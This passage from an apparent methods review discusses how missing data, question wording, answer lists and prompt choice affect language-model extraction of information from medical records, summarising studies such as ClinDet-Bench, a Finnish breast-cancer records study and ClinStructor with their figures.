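Some of the fall from 28% occurred because Marston and colleagues adjusted the later figures to match the ages of the survey's older respondents. Still, the comparison suggests that patients in these practices with no recorded smoking status usually did not currently smoke, though they may have smoked in the past. Practices often recorded people who had given up before the age of 30 as non-smokers, so "never smoked" would be wrong even for some patients with a recorded status.

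### Who gets asked

Missing answers are informative when the gap is related to something about the patient, usually how ill they are. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A study that keeps only patients with full records therefore selects sicker people.

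If the data contain a good measure of how ill each patient is, the analysis can adjust for it. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", a confusing name for gaps that other recorded facts fully explain. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* contrasts these with data "missing not at random", where missing and recorded values still differ systematically after adjustment, for example because nobody recorded how ill the patients were. Smoking status would be missing not at random if doctors were more likely to record it for smokers than for otherwise identical non-smokers.

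Uneven records can also create false associations, as Williams points out. Suppose that two unrelated conditions each affect 20% of 10,000 patients. Half the patients visit often, and their records mention 80% of the conditions they have. The other half visit rarely, and their records mention 20%. Counting unmentioned conditions as "no" would give each condition a rate of 10%, so about 100 patients should have both by chance. But 136 records would mention both, because frequent visitors have more chances to have each condition written down.

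*Association of smoking status with hospitalisation for COVID-19* (Simons, Perski and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly this can distort a comparison. It compared 446 COVID patients at a London hospital trust with 211 patients admitted with other respiratory viruses the year before. The hospital's summary record listed smoking status as unknown for 7.0% of the COVID patients and 75.4% of the others. The researchers then read the full notes, which contained a smoking status for everyone in the analysis.

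| Share who currently smoke | COVID patients | Patients with other viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Summary record, silence read as "no" | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Summary record, silent records dropped | 7.2% | 13.5% |
| After reading the notes | 9.4% | 17.1% |

Treating a missing smoking status as "no" would have made smoking look twice as common among the COVID patients as in the other group, when it was only about half as common. Excluding the patients with no status would at least have shown correctly which group smoked more. The status was missing because the wrong document was used, so this "unknown" was closer to a failed search than to a record with no smoking information. A model given only the summary would miss the same information, however accurate it is.

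The analysis left out another 73 patients because neither source contained their smoking status. Counting them all as never having smoked hardly changed the adjusted result, but counting them all as current smokers removed the association between smoking and the type of infection. Of the 60 COVID patients among them, 37 had died in hospital. Very ill patients can therefore have less information in their records, as well as more, perhaps because some die before anyone asks them about things like smoking.

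Informative gaps can be useful for a model that only has to predict an outcome. A researcher can keep "not documented" as its own category and fit a weight for it, which matters for a system like *ClinStructor*, where many answers are "N/A". Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, warns that such a model depends on recording habits staying the same. If a clinic later introduces a form that requires an answer from every patient, the gaps will no longer mean what they meant in the training data.

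### Leaving the unknowns to ordinary code

Some questionnaires collect the inputs for a clinical score that can't be calculated if any are missing. Asking the model for the score directly can lead it to guess the missing values. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models cases with missing facts and asked whether the patient met a score's threshold, with "unable to determine" as an option. When the models reasoned step by step, 102 of their 125 errors (81.6%) came from assuming plausible values for missing items. Telling the models to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain generally reduced these errors, but it also made some models abstain when the known facts were enough to decide.

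*Unknown is not normal*, a September 2026 study by the Chilean emergency physician Nicolás Vera Zúñiga, tests a way to avoid this problem. A language model marks each input to a risk score as present, absent or unknown, and has to quote the supporting words from the note. If the exact quotation is not in the note, a program changes the answer to unknown. The program then calculates every score that is still possible and asks the clinician only about unknowns that could change the risk category.

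The HEART score for chest pain shows how this works. A total of 0 to 3 is low risk and 4 to 6 is moderate. Troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, adds 0, 1 or 2 points. If the other inputs total 2 and troponin is unknown, the final score could range from 2 (low risk) to 4 (moderate risk), so the program prompts for the result. If they total 0, the score cannot exceed 2, so the patient is at low risk whatever the troponin result and the program doesn't prompt for it.

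Vera Zúñiga compared five policies on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six clinical scores. A simulated clinician answered the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the facts for every policy except the agent, where Claude Opus 5.5 read the note and decided what to ask. "Under-triage" means placing a patient in too low a risk category.

| Policy | Accuracy | Questions per case | Irrelevant questions | Answered too early | Under-triage |
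|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every unknown | 99.4% | 1.78 | 48.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ask only what could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| The same, and confirm doubtful values | 99.7% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Treat missing as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 0.0% | 40.0% | 8.5% |

Asking only the questions that mattered halved their number without reducing accuracy. Treating missing findings as normal put about one patient in twelve in too low a category. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, also worked well as the extractor. It labelled 17% of the explicit negatives unknown, but the program then asked about them, so these errors led to extra questions instead of wrong answers.

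When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, accuracy fell to 87.0% for the policy of asking only what mattered and 83.5% for the agent. The policy of treating missing information as normal scored highest, at 88.0%. It asked few questions and so seldom had to abstain, which the scoring counted as an error. Judging by overall accuracy would therefore have favoured the most dangerous policy, which under-triaged 8.4% of patients, compared with 0.3% for the policy of asking only what mattered.

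The study also applied the extraction and the code to 584 published case reports. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category. The share was 90% for PERC, a rule for excluding a blood clot in the lung, and 13% for HEART. PERC excludes a clot only if the patient meets all eight criteria, so a single failed criterion determines the result. HEART adds up several inputs, and one missing input can leave two categories possible. A researcher working with old records usually has nobody to ask, but can store "low or moderate" as the answer and calculate a range for the whole group, as with smoking.

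The 52% depends on the mix of scores and on how well the model read the reports. It was 47% with Qwen3.5-9B as the extractor. In the same study, treating missing information as normal gave the right category for 69% of the reports, but this figure is hard to interpret because the benchmark that supplied the correct answers also treats unmentioned findings as absent or normal. Many of the mismatches therefore probably come from differences in extraction or calculation.

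The synthetic notes were tidier than real ones, and a Claude model wrote them, which may have helped the Claude extractor. The simulation removed each input with the same probability whether it was normal or abnormal, so an input's absence carried no information about its value, as in the middle row of the table of 1,000 patients. In real notes, where clinicians are more likely to record abnormal findings than normal ones, treating an unmentioned finding as normal should do less harm than the 8.5% suggests. It could do more harm for findings that clinicians tend to avoid recording.

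## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

In 1941 the survey researcher Donald Rugg published an experiment comparing two wordings of one question. When asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% of one group of Americans said it should not. When asked whether the country should forbid such speeches, only 46% of a comparable group said it should. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, so changing one verb changed the result by 16 percentage points, perhaps because "forbid" sounds harsher.

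Each person heard only one version, so Rugg could compare the two totals but couldn't tell who would have changed their answer. The share who would have changed could be well above 16%, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. A researcher who uses a language model can ask both versions about each record, in separate prompts, and calculate the flip rate, which is the share of answers that differ.

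A change in the answer caused by wording is also harder to justify when the questions are about medical records. Many people have no settled view on speeches against democracy until someone asks them, but a clinic letter contains the same facts however the researcher words the question.

### Rewording that changes the meaning

A changed answer is a fault only if the rewording kept the question's meaning. "Does she smoke?" and "Has she ever smoked?" are similar questions with different meanings. A model that answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second has read the invented letter correctly.

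| Wording | Alternative wording | Answers the letter supports |
|---|---|---|
| Does she smoke? | Is she a current smoker? | No to both |
| Does she smoke? | Has she ever smoked? | No, then yes |
| Was her blood pressure raised at this visit? | Does she have chronic high blood pressure? | Yes, then not documented |

Researchers can change a question's meaning without noticing. Nardoni and colleagues meant to ask which scan had confirmed the clot, but they asked the model which scan it would choose.

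Automatic checks can also miss rewordings that change the meaning. A common method scores how similar two sentences are, but Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as highly similar. They keep a rewording only if each version logically implies the other. "She smokes" implies "she has smoked", but the reverse doesn't hold, so that pair would fail.

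### Prompts by twelve clinicians

The largest wording effects come from an early study of small models. For *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) hired 20 doctors, nurses and other medical professionals to write instructions for 16 tasks on hospital notes, such as deciding whether a patient abused alcohol or listing the drugs in a note. Twelve of them wrote usable instructions for every task, and the researchers tested those instructions on seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

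For some combinations of task and model, the best and worst of the 12 prompts differed by as much as 0.6 in AUC, or 0.4 in F1 on the extraction tasks. AUC cannot exceed 1, so in the most extreme case the worst prompt scored 0.4 or less, below the 0.5 of random guessing. People who had used language models before did not reliably write better prompts. Models with extra medical training were especially sensitive to wording, but when Alkaeed and colleagues tested newer models on examination questions, they found that such training had no consistent effect.

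Wording also affected some patients more than others. When Asclepius, one of the medical models, predicted deaths in hospital, its AUC was up to 0.35 lower for non-white patients than for white patients, depending on the prompt. Only 49 of the 160 patients were non-white, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers limited each prompt to 2,048 tokens, so they cut long notes into pieces and counted a note as positive if any piece was. This can magnify a small effect of wording. If a note has ten pieces, two prompts with false "yes" rates of 1% and 5% per piece would have rates of about 10% and 40% per note. The 12 people who wrote the instructions also started from scratch, which leaves more room for differences in meaning than rewording a finished question does.

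### Two wordings of 21 questions

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), which used the records of 183 patients who had come for breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment in one hospital region. An oncologist answered up to 21 questions about each patient, such as which breast the cancer was in, and 1,664 of these answers became the reference standard. Fourteen open models then read each patient's record and answered the same questions in two wordings. The record, instructions and permitted answers stayed the same, and the researchers switched off the random element in the models' output, so any difference between a model's two answers came from the wording.

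| System | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, second wording | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.9% | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.1% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3% | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.6% | 68.2% | 83.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.4% | 51.2% | 43.4% |
| Keyword search | 45.4% | 45.4% | 100% |

The three best models therefore had flip rates of only 2% to 3%.

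The scoring program had marked 78 of Llama-3.1-70B's answers to the original wording as wrong. The same oncologist then reviewed these and judged 15 to be correct, 15 to be wrong in ways unlikely to affect care, and 48 to be wrong in ways that could affect diagnosis or treatment. Those 48 are 2.9% of all 1,664 answers.

The program had also found 38 questions that the model answered correctly in one wording and incorrectly in the other. After review, 35 of these remained. The error was minor in 19 of them and clinically significant in the other 16, which were about 1% of all the questions.

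Like Rugg's totals, the accuracy figures don't show most of these changes. They imply that the original wording was right in about 28 of the 38 cases and the second wording in about 10. That difference of 18 answers changes accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, and the other changes cancel out.

The flip rate is probably higher in everyday use, because the researchers removed the questions most open to interpretation. Two months after the first round, the oncologist answered 1,927 questions again without seeing the earlier answers. The oncologist gave the same answer to 87.4% of them, and the researchers dropped the other 242. If Llama-3.1-70B had changed its answer on a third of those, its overall consistency would have been about 93%. Its 97.3% covers only the questions that were kept, while the oncologist's 87.4% covers all 1,927, so the two figures don't show that the model is more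 consistent than the oncologist.

The rewording was also mild. For example, "Has the patient received neoadjuvant therapy?" became "Was the patient a recipient of neoadjuvant therapy?" Saukkoriipi and colleagues add that listing the permitted answers in the prompt may have made the models more consistent. However, a few pairs differ slightly in meaning. One version asks for the maximum diameter of the largest tumour, and the other asks how wide the tumour is. A pathologist may measure a tumour in several directions, so different answers could both be defensible.

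Accuracy varied much more between questions than between wordings. Averaged across the models, it ranged from 62.8% on whether the patient had received neoadjuvant therapy (drug treatment before surgery) to 93.7% on which breast was affected. On neoadjuvant therapy, the best model scored 98.7% and the weakest 4.7%. The only permitted answers were "yes" and "no", so random guessing would have scored about 50%, and the weakest model was making the same mistake nearly every time. It may have been counting any drug treatment for cancer, including treatment after surgery.

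The standard prompt did not define neoadjuvant therapy. In another experiment, the researchers added a definition or explanation to each question, but the effect on accuracy is unclear. The reported overall accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. However, the nine accuracies printed for that experiment are identical to those for a different one, in which the program picked the permitted answer with the highest probability, so one set is probably a copying error.

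### Consistent but wrong

Consistency measures only the effect of wording, so a method can be consistent and still be wrong. The keyword search in the table above ignored the question's wording and chose whichever permitted answer appeared most often in the record. It was perfectly consistent but wrong more than half the time. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to both wordings 94.2% of the time but was wrong about a fifth of the time.

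Even the most accurate model mostly repeated its mistakes when the question was reworded. Of the 78 answers that the program marked wrong under the original wording, about 68 were still wrong under the second, and about 60 were the same wrong answer. Rewording the question does not correct errors caused by misleading text in the record.

High accuracy limits how many answers can change. If each question has only one right answer, at least one of any two different answers must be wrong. A model that is 95% accurate with each of two wordings can therefore change its answer on at most 10% of the questions, while one that is 50% accurate with each can change its answer on all of them. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the same answer to both wordings less than half the time, yet its accuracy was 50.4% with one and 51.2% with the other. A researcher who compared only these two figures would have concluded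 that the wording hardly mattered.

An average across questions can also hide a few very unstable ones. If 20 questions each have 99% consistency and one has 60%, the average is still just over 97%. Saukkoriipi and colleagues published accuracy for each question but consistency only for all of them together, so the paper doesn't show how Llama-3.1-70B's 38 changes between right and wrong were spread across the questions. In the worst case, about 34 of the 38 could have concerned neoadjuvant therapy, which the study scored for 75 patients. Nearly half of the answers about that therapy would then depend on the wording, and the overall consistency would still be 97.3%. A researcher who needs only one or two of the variables should therefore check the flip rate for each of them.

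### Changing the prompt, the model and the value set

Murin compared the effect of wording with the effects of two other choices a researcher makes, the model and the value set, using the 17 items about discharge summaries, each answered yes, no or not documented. One of the three prompts was mainly continuous prose, one told the model to find evidence before choosing each answer, and one was a questionnaire. Murin ran all three on the same 1,500 summaries with both GPT-5.4 nano and the larger GPT-5.4, then recalculated the results with "no" and "not documented" merged into one answer.

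Murin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two prompts each return "not documented" for 90% of summaries and "yes" for the rest. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of summaries by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

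| What changed | Median kappa, three answers | Median kappa, "no" and "not documented" merged |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, with GPT-5.4 nano | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| The prompt, with GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| The model, with the same prompt | 0.32 to 0.43 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Changing the model altered the answers more than changing the prompt did. When there were three possible answers, the larger model was no more consistent across prompts than the smaller one, but it was clearly more consistent once Murin merged two of the answers. The larger model was therefore more consistent about whether a finding was present, but not about whether its absence was stated explicitly.

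Items again differed widely, which the overall figures don't show. With three answers, switching to the larger model raised kappa by 0.42 for cognitive impairment and lowered it by 0.40 for acute kidney injury. After "no" and "not documented" were merged, the larger model's kappa for kidney injury was 0.06 higher than the smaller model's. So the larger model's answers to the different prompts must have differed mainly in whether they recorded a patient without kidney injury as "no" or "not documented".

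Murin treats the three prompts as different phrasings of the same questions, but their rules differ in places. For a patient who was delirious in hospital but had no dementia, the prose prompt calls for "no" on cognitive impairment. The evidence-first prompt allows either "no" or "not documented". The questionnaire prompt allows "no" only when the note explicitly excludes impairment. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from different instructions, not from the model reading the notes inconsistently. Cognitive impairment was also among the items where merging "no" and "not documented" raised agreement most.

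The study's prompts also agree more often than prompts written independently by, say, two hospitals would. Before the main tests, an automated procedure rewrote the questionnaire prompt to remove patterns of disagreement with the other two. This cut the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75 on a development set.

The model also had to choose the main reason for each admission from a list of 47. Changing the prompt changed the chosen reason for about one summary in eight with GPT-5.4, and for between a quarter and a third with GPT-5.4 nano. Changing the model while keeping the prompt changed it for nearly half the summaries. Some of these changes were probably improvements, because the larger model used vague categories such as "other" much less often, but Murin had no reference standard to test this. Either way, a researcher who switches models halfway through a project could mistake the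 effect for a change in the patients.

Compressing a model can also change its accuracy. When Saukkoriipi and colleagues stored Llama-3.1-70B's parameters at 8-bit precision to save memory, its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 65.1%. At 4-bit precision, which saves even more memory, accuracy was 92.1%. No rewording in their study affected this model nearly as much as 8-bit precision did.

### Choosing a prompt for stability

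If some prompts are less fragile than others, a researcher can look for one that is both accurate and stable. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, tried to automate this search. For each record they compared the answer from a base prompt with the answers from three paraphrases of it. The record's flip rate is the share of paraphrases that give a different answer:

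flip rate = (number of paraphrases whose answer differs from the base answer) / (number of paraphrases).

If one of the three paraphrases changes the answer, the record's flip rate is 1/3. The prompt's flip rate is the average over all records.

The search starts with one prompt, measures its accuracy and flip rate, and collects the records where the answer was wrong or unstable. A language model reads these failures and proposes new prompts. The program then gives each prompt a score,

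J = a × accuracy − b × flip rate,

and keeps the best candidate if it beats the current prompt. Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared a search for accuracy alone (a = 1, b = 0) with a joint search that gave both aims equal weight (a = b = 0.5).

They used three tasks. The first was to decide whether a patient's chart supported a clinician's request for information, and the second was to judge whether a model's response to such a request was correct. In the third, which is closest to a questionnaire, the model had to classify a patient's multiple sclerosis into one of six categories, including "not documented" and "unknown".

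| Task | Model | Flip rate, accuracy only | Flip rate, joint | Accuracy, accuracy only | Accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chart support the request? | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% | 78.7% |
| | Llama-4 Maverick | 30.9% | 3.6% | 63.3% | 52.7% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 24.9% | 24.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Is the response correct? | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.9% | 1.8% | 68.0% | 65.3% |
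| | Llama-4 Maverick | 22.9% | 16.9% | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 45.3% | 26.2% | 58.0% | 53.3% |
| Type of multiple sclerosis | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.3% | 8.2% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| | Llama-4 Maverick | 22.0% | 19.6% | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1% | 15.6% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

The joint search lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine comparisons, but it also lowered accuracy in seven. On average, the flip rate fell by 7.4 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7.

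This scoring can favor a stable prompt that is often wrong. The biggest improvement in stability was for Llama-4 Maverick on the first task, where the joint search cut the flip rate from 30.9% to 3.6%, but accuracy fell to 52.7%, little better than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. The joint score still rose from 0.16 to 0.25, because a one-point drop in the flip rate offsets a one-point drop in accuracy. A prompt that made the model answer "yes" every time would have a flip rate of zero. For most medical questionnaires, it would be safer to set a minimum accuracy and then choose the most stable prompt that reaches it.

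This study is small, and its results are best read as a demonstration. Each search used 50 examples, so one answer changes accuracy by two percentage points, and the researchers ran each search only three times. They also seem to have measured the final prompts on the same examples they used to select them. All four authors work for Century Health, which runs a commercial system for chart abstraction and now includes flip rates in its testing. The company therefore has an interest in the method, although the published figures show the method's drawbacks plainly.

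Accuracy and stability don't always go together. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried several prompts with one model, prompts with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates. A model's confidence was also not a good guide to stability. Records with stable answers tended to have more confident answers, but the rank correlation was only 0.20, and with so few records it could be due to chance.

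### Positive and negative questions

A question can also lean towards one answer, as Rugg's did. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6,614 pairs of questions that a patient might ask, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Eight models answered each question from the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model then classified each answer by its conclusion, for example that the outcome was more common or less common with the treatment.

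The models' conclusions agreed for 72.0% of the pairs of differently framed questions. When Yun and colleagues had the models answer the positive question twice, the two conclusions agreed only 76.2% of the time, because the models' output contained a random element. Randomness therefore accounts for 23.8 percentage points of the disagreement between differently framed questions, and framing for the other 4.2.

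Framing had a larger effect in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view over four turns. In those conversations, answers agreed 70.7% of the time between opposite framings and 78.4% between repeats. For single questions, which are closer to a medical questionnaire, the figures were 72.4% and 75.4%. Replacing technical terms with plain language made no significant difference.

The models read trial summaries rather than patient records and had to weigh evidence. Framing probably affects that task more than it affects looking up whether a patient smokes. Some of the pairs are also not exact opposites. A treatment can be neither entirely safe nor dangerous, and "How ineffective is X?" assumes that the treatment doesn't work, which is a separate problem from framing. Even so, neutral wording has no drawback, so "What does the record state about spread to other organs?" is a better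 choice than "The cancer has not spread, has it?"

Repeating a question in the same words is also a useful control for any study of flip rates. Murin, like Saukkoriipi and colleagues, removed most of the need for it by switching off random sampling. Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not report how often the same prompt gave different answers, so an unknown share of their flips may be unrelated to wording.

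### The order and names of the answers

The list of permitted answers is part of the wording too. People who read a list tend to favour the options near the top, while people who hear it read aloud tend to favour those near the end. Several studies of multiple-choice tests have found that language models can also be sensitive to the order of options.

Saukkoriipi and colleagues listed the options alphabetically to avoid this problem. That stops the researcher from hinting at the answer by putting it first, but it doesn't stop a model from favouring a particular position. Alphabetical order always puts "no" before "yes", so a model that leaned towards the first option would lean towards "no" in both wordings, and the consistency figure would not reveal it. The researchers did not test other orders. Reversing the list for a sample of records would show whether the order matters for a given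 model and question.

The names of the options matter as well. In the tests of abstention, models chose "None of the Above" more readily than "I don't know". Murin's results suggest that vague names also make answers less stable. When the three prompts asked how well a patient could manage daily activities, with the options "independent", "assisted", "dependent" and "not documented", any two prompts produced the same answer for more than 96% of summaries. When they asked for the patient's condition at discharge, with options that included "stable", "improved" and "unchanged", agreement was between 70% and 84%, since a patient whose condition is stable may also be unchanged.

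Catch-all categories had a similar problem. GPT-5.4 nano put 15.5% of admissions in the category for unexplained symptoms other than chest pain and fainting when given the questionnaire prompt, 9.3% with the prose prompt and 5.1% with the evidence-first prompt. A hospital counting such admissions could get about three times as many with one prompt as with another, using the same patients and categories.

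## What is missed when only anticipated questions are asked?

A model can answer all three questions about the invented clinic letter correctly and still leave out that the woman stopped taking her tablets because of their cost, which is the fact her next doctor most needs. An accuracy score would not reveal this omission, because it covers only the questions on the questionnaire.

### The limit on what the answers can contain

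Suppose a clinic has letters about three women with raised blood pressure who differ only in what happened with their tablets.

| What the letter reports | Smokes now | Ever smoked | Diabetes | A sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stopped them because of their cost | No | Yes | Not documented | Find a cheaper drug |
| She stopped them because they made her dizzy | No | Yes | Not documented | Try a different drug |
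| She takes them every day | No | Yes | Not documented | Consider a higher dose or a second drug |

The three women's answers are identical, so any person or prediction program that receives only those answers has to treat the women alike, however good the program is.

This is an instance of a general theorem, the data processing inequality. Let R be the record, A the answers and Y some later outcome, such as a stroke. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The model produces the answers from the record alone, so

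I(A; Y) ≤ I(R; Y).

The two sides are equal only if the answers keep everything in the record that is relevant to the outcome. The model's medical knowledge and the randomness in its output cannot overcome this limit, because neither contains facts about this particular woman.

In an invented example, 200 women have the same three answers. Half of them have stopped their tablets, and 30% of that half go into hospital within a year, compared with 10% of the other half. Based on the answers alone, every woman's estimated risk is 20%, and the AUC within the group is 50%. Adding a column that records who had stopped would raise the AUC to 66%.

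The limit compares the answers with the record they came from. It is consistent with *Paging Dr. GPT*, where a model's answers improved on tabular data because the tables lacked information in the discharge summaries. The limit also assumes the best possible use of the record. A small program with few cases to learn from might do better with 50 tidy answers than with a long, messy note, so how much a questionnaire loses in practice has to be measured.

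### What people leave out when they have a list

Survey researchers have measured a similar loss by asking comparable groups the same question with and without a list of answers. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* covers more than 200 experiments from 34 surveys, including comparisons of open and closed questions. In one experiment, Schuman and Presser asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job.

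| Answer | With a list of five | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the list | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the list | 15.4% |
| Working conditions | Not on the list | 14.9% |

The other three options on the list were high income, job security and short hours. Nearly 60% of the answers people gave without a list matched none of the five options. When people had the list, only 1% of their answers fell outside it, so a researcher with only those results would have seen no sign that anything was missing. The list also affected comparisons between groups. Men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the list, but the open answers showed no such difference.

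Schuman and Presser then built a better list from the open answers, but it covered only 58% of what people said when asked without a list.

A good list can also go out of date. Late in 1976, Gallup asked Americans an open question about the country's most important problem, and energy was not among the top seven or so answers. In March 1977, after a winter of regional fuel shortages, 23% of respondents named it, according to Resources' *public perceptions of the energy problem*. A list drawn from the leading answers of 1976 would have omitted it. Similarly, a questionnaire about chest infections written in 2019 would have had no question about COVID-19.

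Listing an answer also draws people towards it. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Among those who heard five options but were free to name something else, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who heard no options.

Medical records have an advantage over survey respondents because they don't change after a model reads them. A researcher who later thinks of asking about the cost of medicines can go back to the same letter, since a fact missing from the table is still in the hospital's files. The difficulty is thinking of the question, and researchers have tried several ways of getting a model to help.

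### Questions proposed by a model

The 50 questions in *ClinStructor* came from a model given 1,000 admission notes, half of them about patients who died. The model proposed questions whose answers should help predict death, and gave each a short name and an importance score from 0 to 1.

Many of the 20,000 proposals repeated the same question in slightly different words. A program put two proposals in the same cluster if they had exactly the same question or the same short name, so "What is the patient's age?" and "What is the patient's current age?" were grouped if the model had called both "patient_age". The program then kept one question from each of the 50 clusters with the highest total scores. A larger model answered these 50 questions in free text for every patient, and a smaller model learned to predict death from the answers.

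Adding up the scores favours questions that come up often. A question that the model proposes for 900 notes, with a score of 0.9 each time, gets a total of 810. If only ten of the 1,000 notes mention a patient who stopped treatment because of its cost, a question about that can total at most 10, even with the highest score every time. The prompt also specified "generalizable" questions. This is reasonable for predicting deaths across thousands of patients, but the method will tend to find questions that an experienced doctor would have listed anyway.

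The list from one of the two models, Qwen2.5-32B, fits this description. It covers topics such as age, medicines, vital signs, past illnesses and smoking, but has no question about why a patient stopped a medicine. It also repeats itself, although Karthikeyan K and colleagues report finding no duplicates. It has separate questions about chronic conditions and chronic diseases, and a question about vital signs as well as others about blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate.

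The free-text answers make up a little for the narrow questions. A model asked what medicines the woman in the letter was taking could reply that she had stopped her tablets because of the cost, which a value set of drug names could not record.

The researchers trained models on the answers to only the top 10, 20, 30 or 40 questions to see how many were needed. The figures are AUCs for predicting death.

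| Model trained on the answers | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 30 | Top 40 | All 50 | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.741 | 0.849 | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.869 | 0.882 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.882 |

For each row, a larger model of the same family wrote and answered a different list of questions. The first ten questions on LLaMA's list did almost as well as all 50, but adding the second ten on Qwen's list raised AUC by nearly 11 points. Those ten questions covered the primary diagnosis, the patient's mental status and recent changes in breathing, among other things, and these three had all ranked below allergies and family history. The importance scores were therefore a poor guide to which answers would help most.

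Questions after the first 20 added little, but the answers remained less useful for prediction than the full notes. Karthikeyan K and colleagues trained eight models on each, and all eight did worse with the answers, by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points of AUC. The two smallest models lost the most. Unasked questions may explain only part of this gap, because wrong answers also lose information and the full notes contain details, such as race, that a researcher may want to keep out of a prediction. The questionnaire may also lose more than these figures suggest, because the small models had help from much larger ones that read the notes for them.

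Many of the 50 questions were also unhelpful for a given patient. Nearly 40% of LLaMA's answers and 50% of Qwen's were "N/A", which could mean that the question did not apply or that the note lacked the information. The average patient therefore had only 25 to 30 substantive answers, and no question covered facts peculiar to that patient.

The answers can leave out important facts even when AUC falls only slightly. A fact might matter for only 1% of patients but be the most important line in their records. About 2% of the pairs that AUC compares would include one of these patients, so even a perfect column for that fact could raise AUC by no more than about two points.

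### Longer lists and related questions

Experts can also write a longer list, and the choice of list can matter a great deal. In *LLM-MINE*, Shao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a small open model look for signs of dementia in hospital discharge notes, using two lists. The first had ten items, including high blood pressure, family history and two memory problems. The second, written after consulting dementia experts, had 27 items on memory, planning, language, finding one's way and behaviour.

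The researchers then had a program sort patients into two groups using only their answers, and compared the groups with the patients' diagnoses. On a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the first list scored 0.052, the second 0.277 and both together 0.290. So answers to the second list distinguished people with cognitive problems from those without much better than answers to the first.

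The second list also seems to have produced many false answers. With it, the model recorded missed appointments in 799 of 1,000 notes about people who had no diagnosis of cognitive impairment, which is hard to believe. The model read long notes in pieces, and a symptom counted if the model reported it for any piece, which can add false answers. Three people checked a sample of 20 notes, but only for the first list.

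One item, misplacing things, was on both lists. For the same 992 notes about patients with mild cognitive impairment, the model recorded it in 582 with the first list and 918 with the second. The other items on the lists probably caused the difference. Survey researchers call it a context effect when the answer to one question depends on the questions around it. Adding questions to catch more facts may therefore change the answers to the existing questions.

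Another approach is to ask several questions about the same thing. In *Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)*, Muric, Delay and Minton (2024) start with a main question, such as whether a patient speaks English, which records seldom state outright. A language model writes four related questions, such as whether the patient has needed an interpreter, and answers all five with "yes", "no" or "unknown". A program converts these answers to 1, 0 or 0.5, and a conventional classifier, trained on labelled records, combines the five numbers into one answer.

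GPT-4's average score over 17 tasks rose from 0.700 with the main question alone to 0.892 with the full method. Twelve of the tasks were to check whether patients met a criterion for entering a clinical trial, using 86 patients' records. For the criterion of speaking English, the score rose from 0.233 to 0.965, or from about 20 correct answers to 83.

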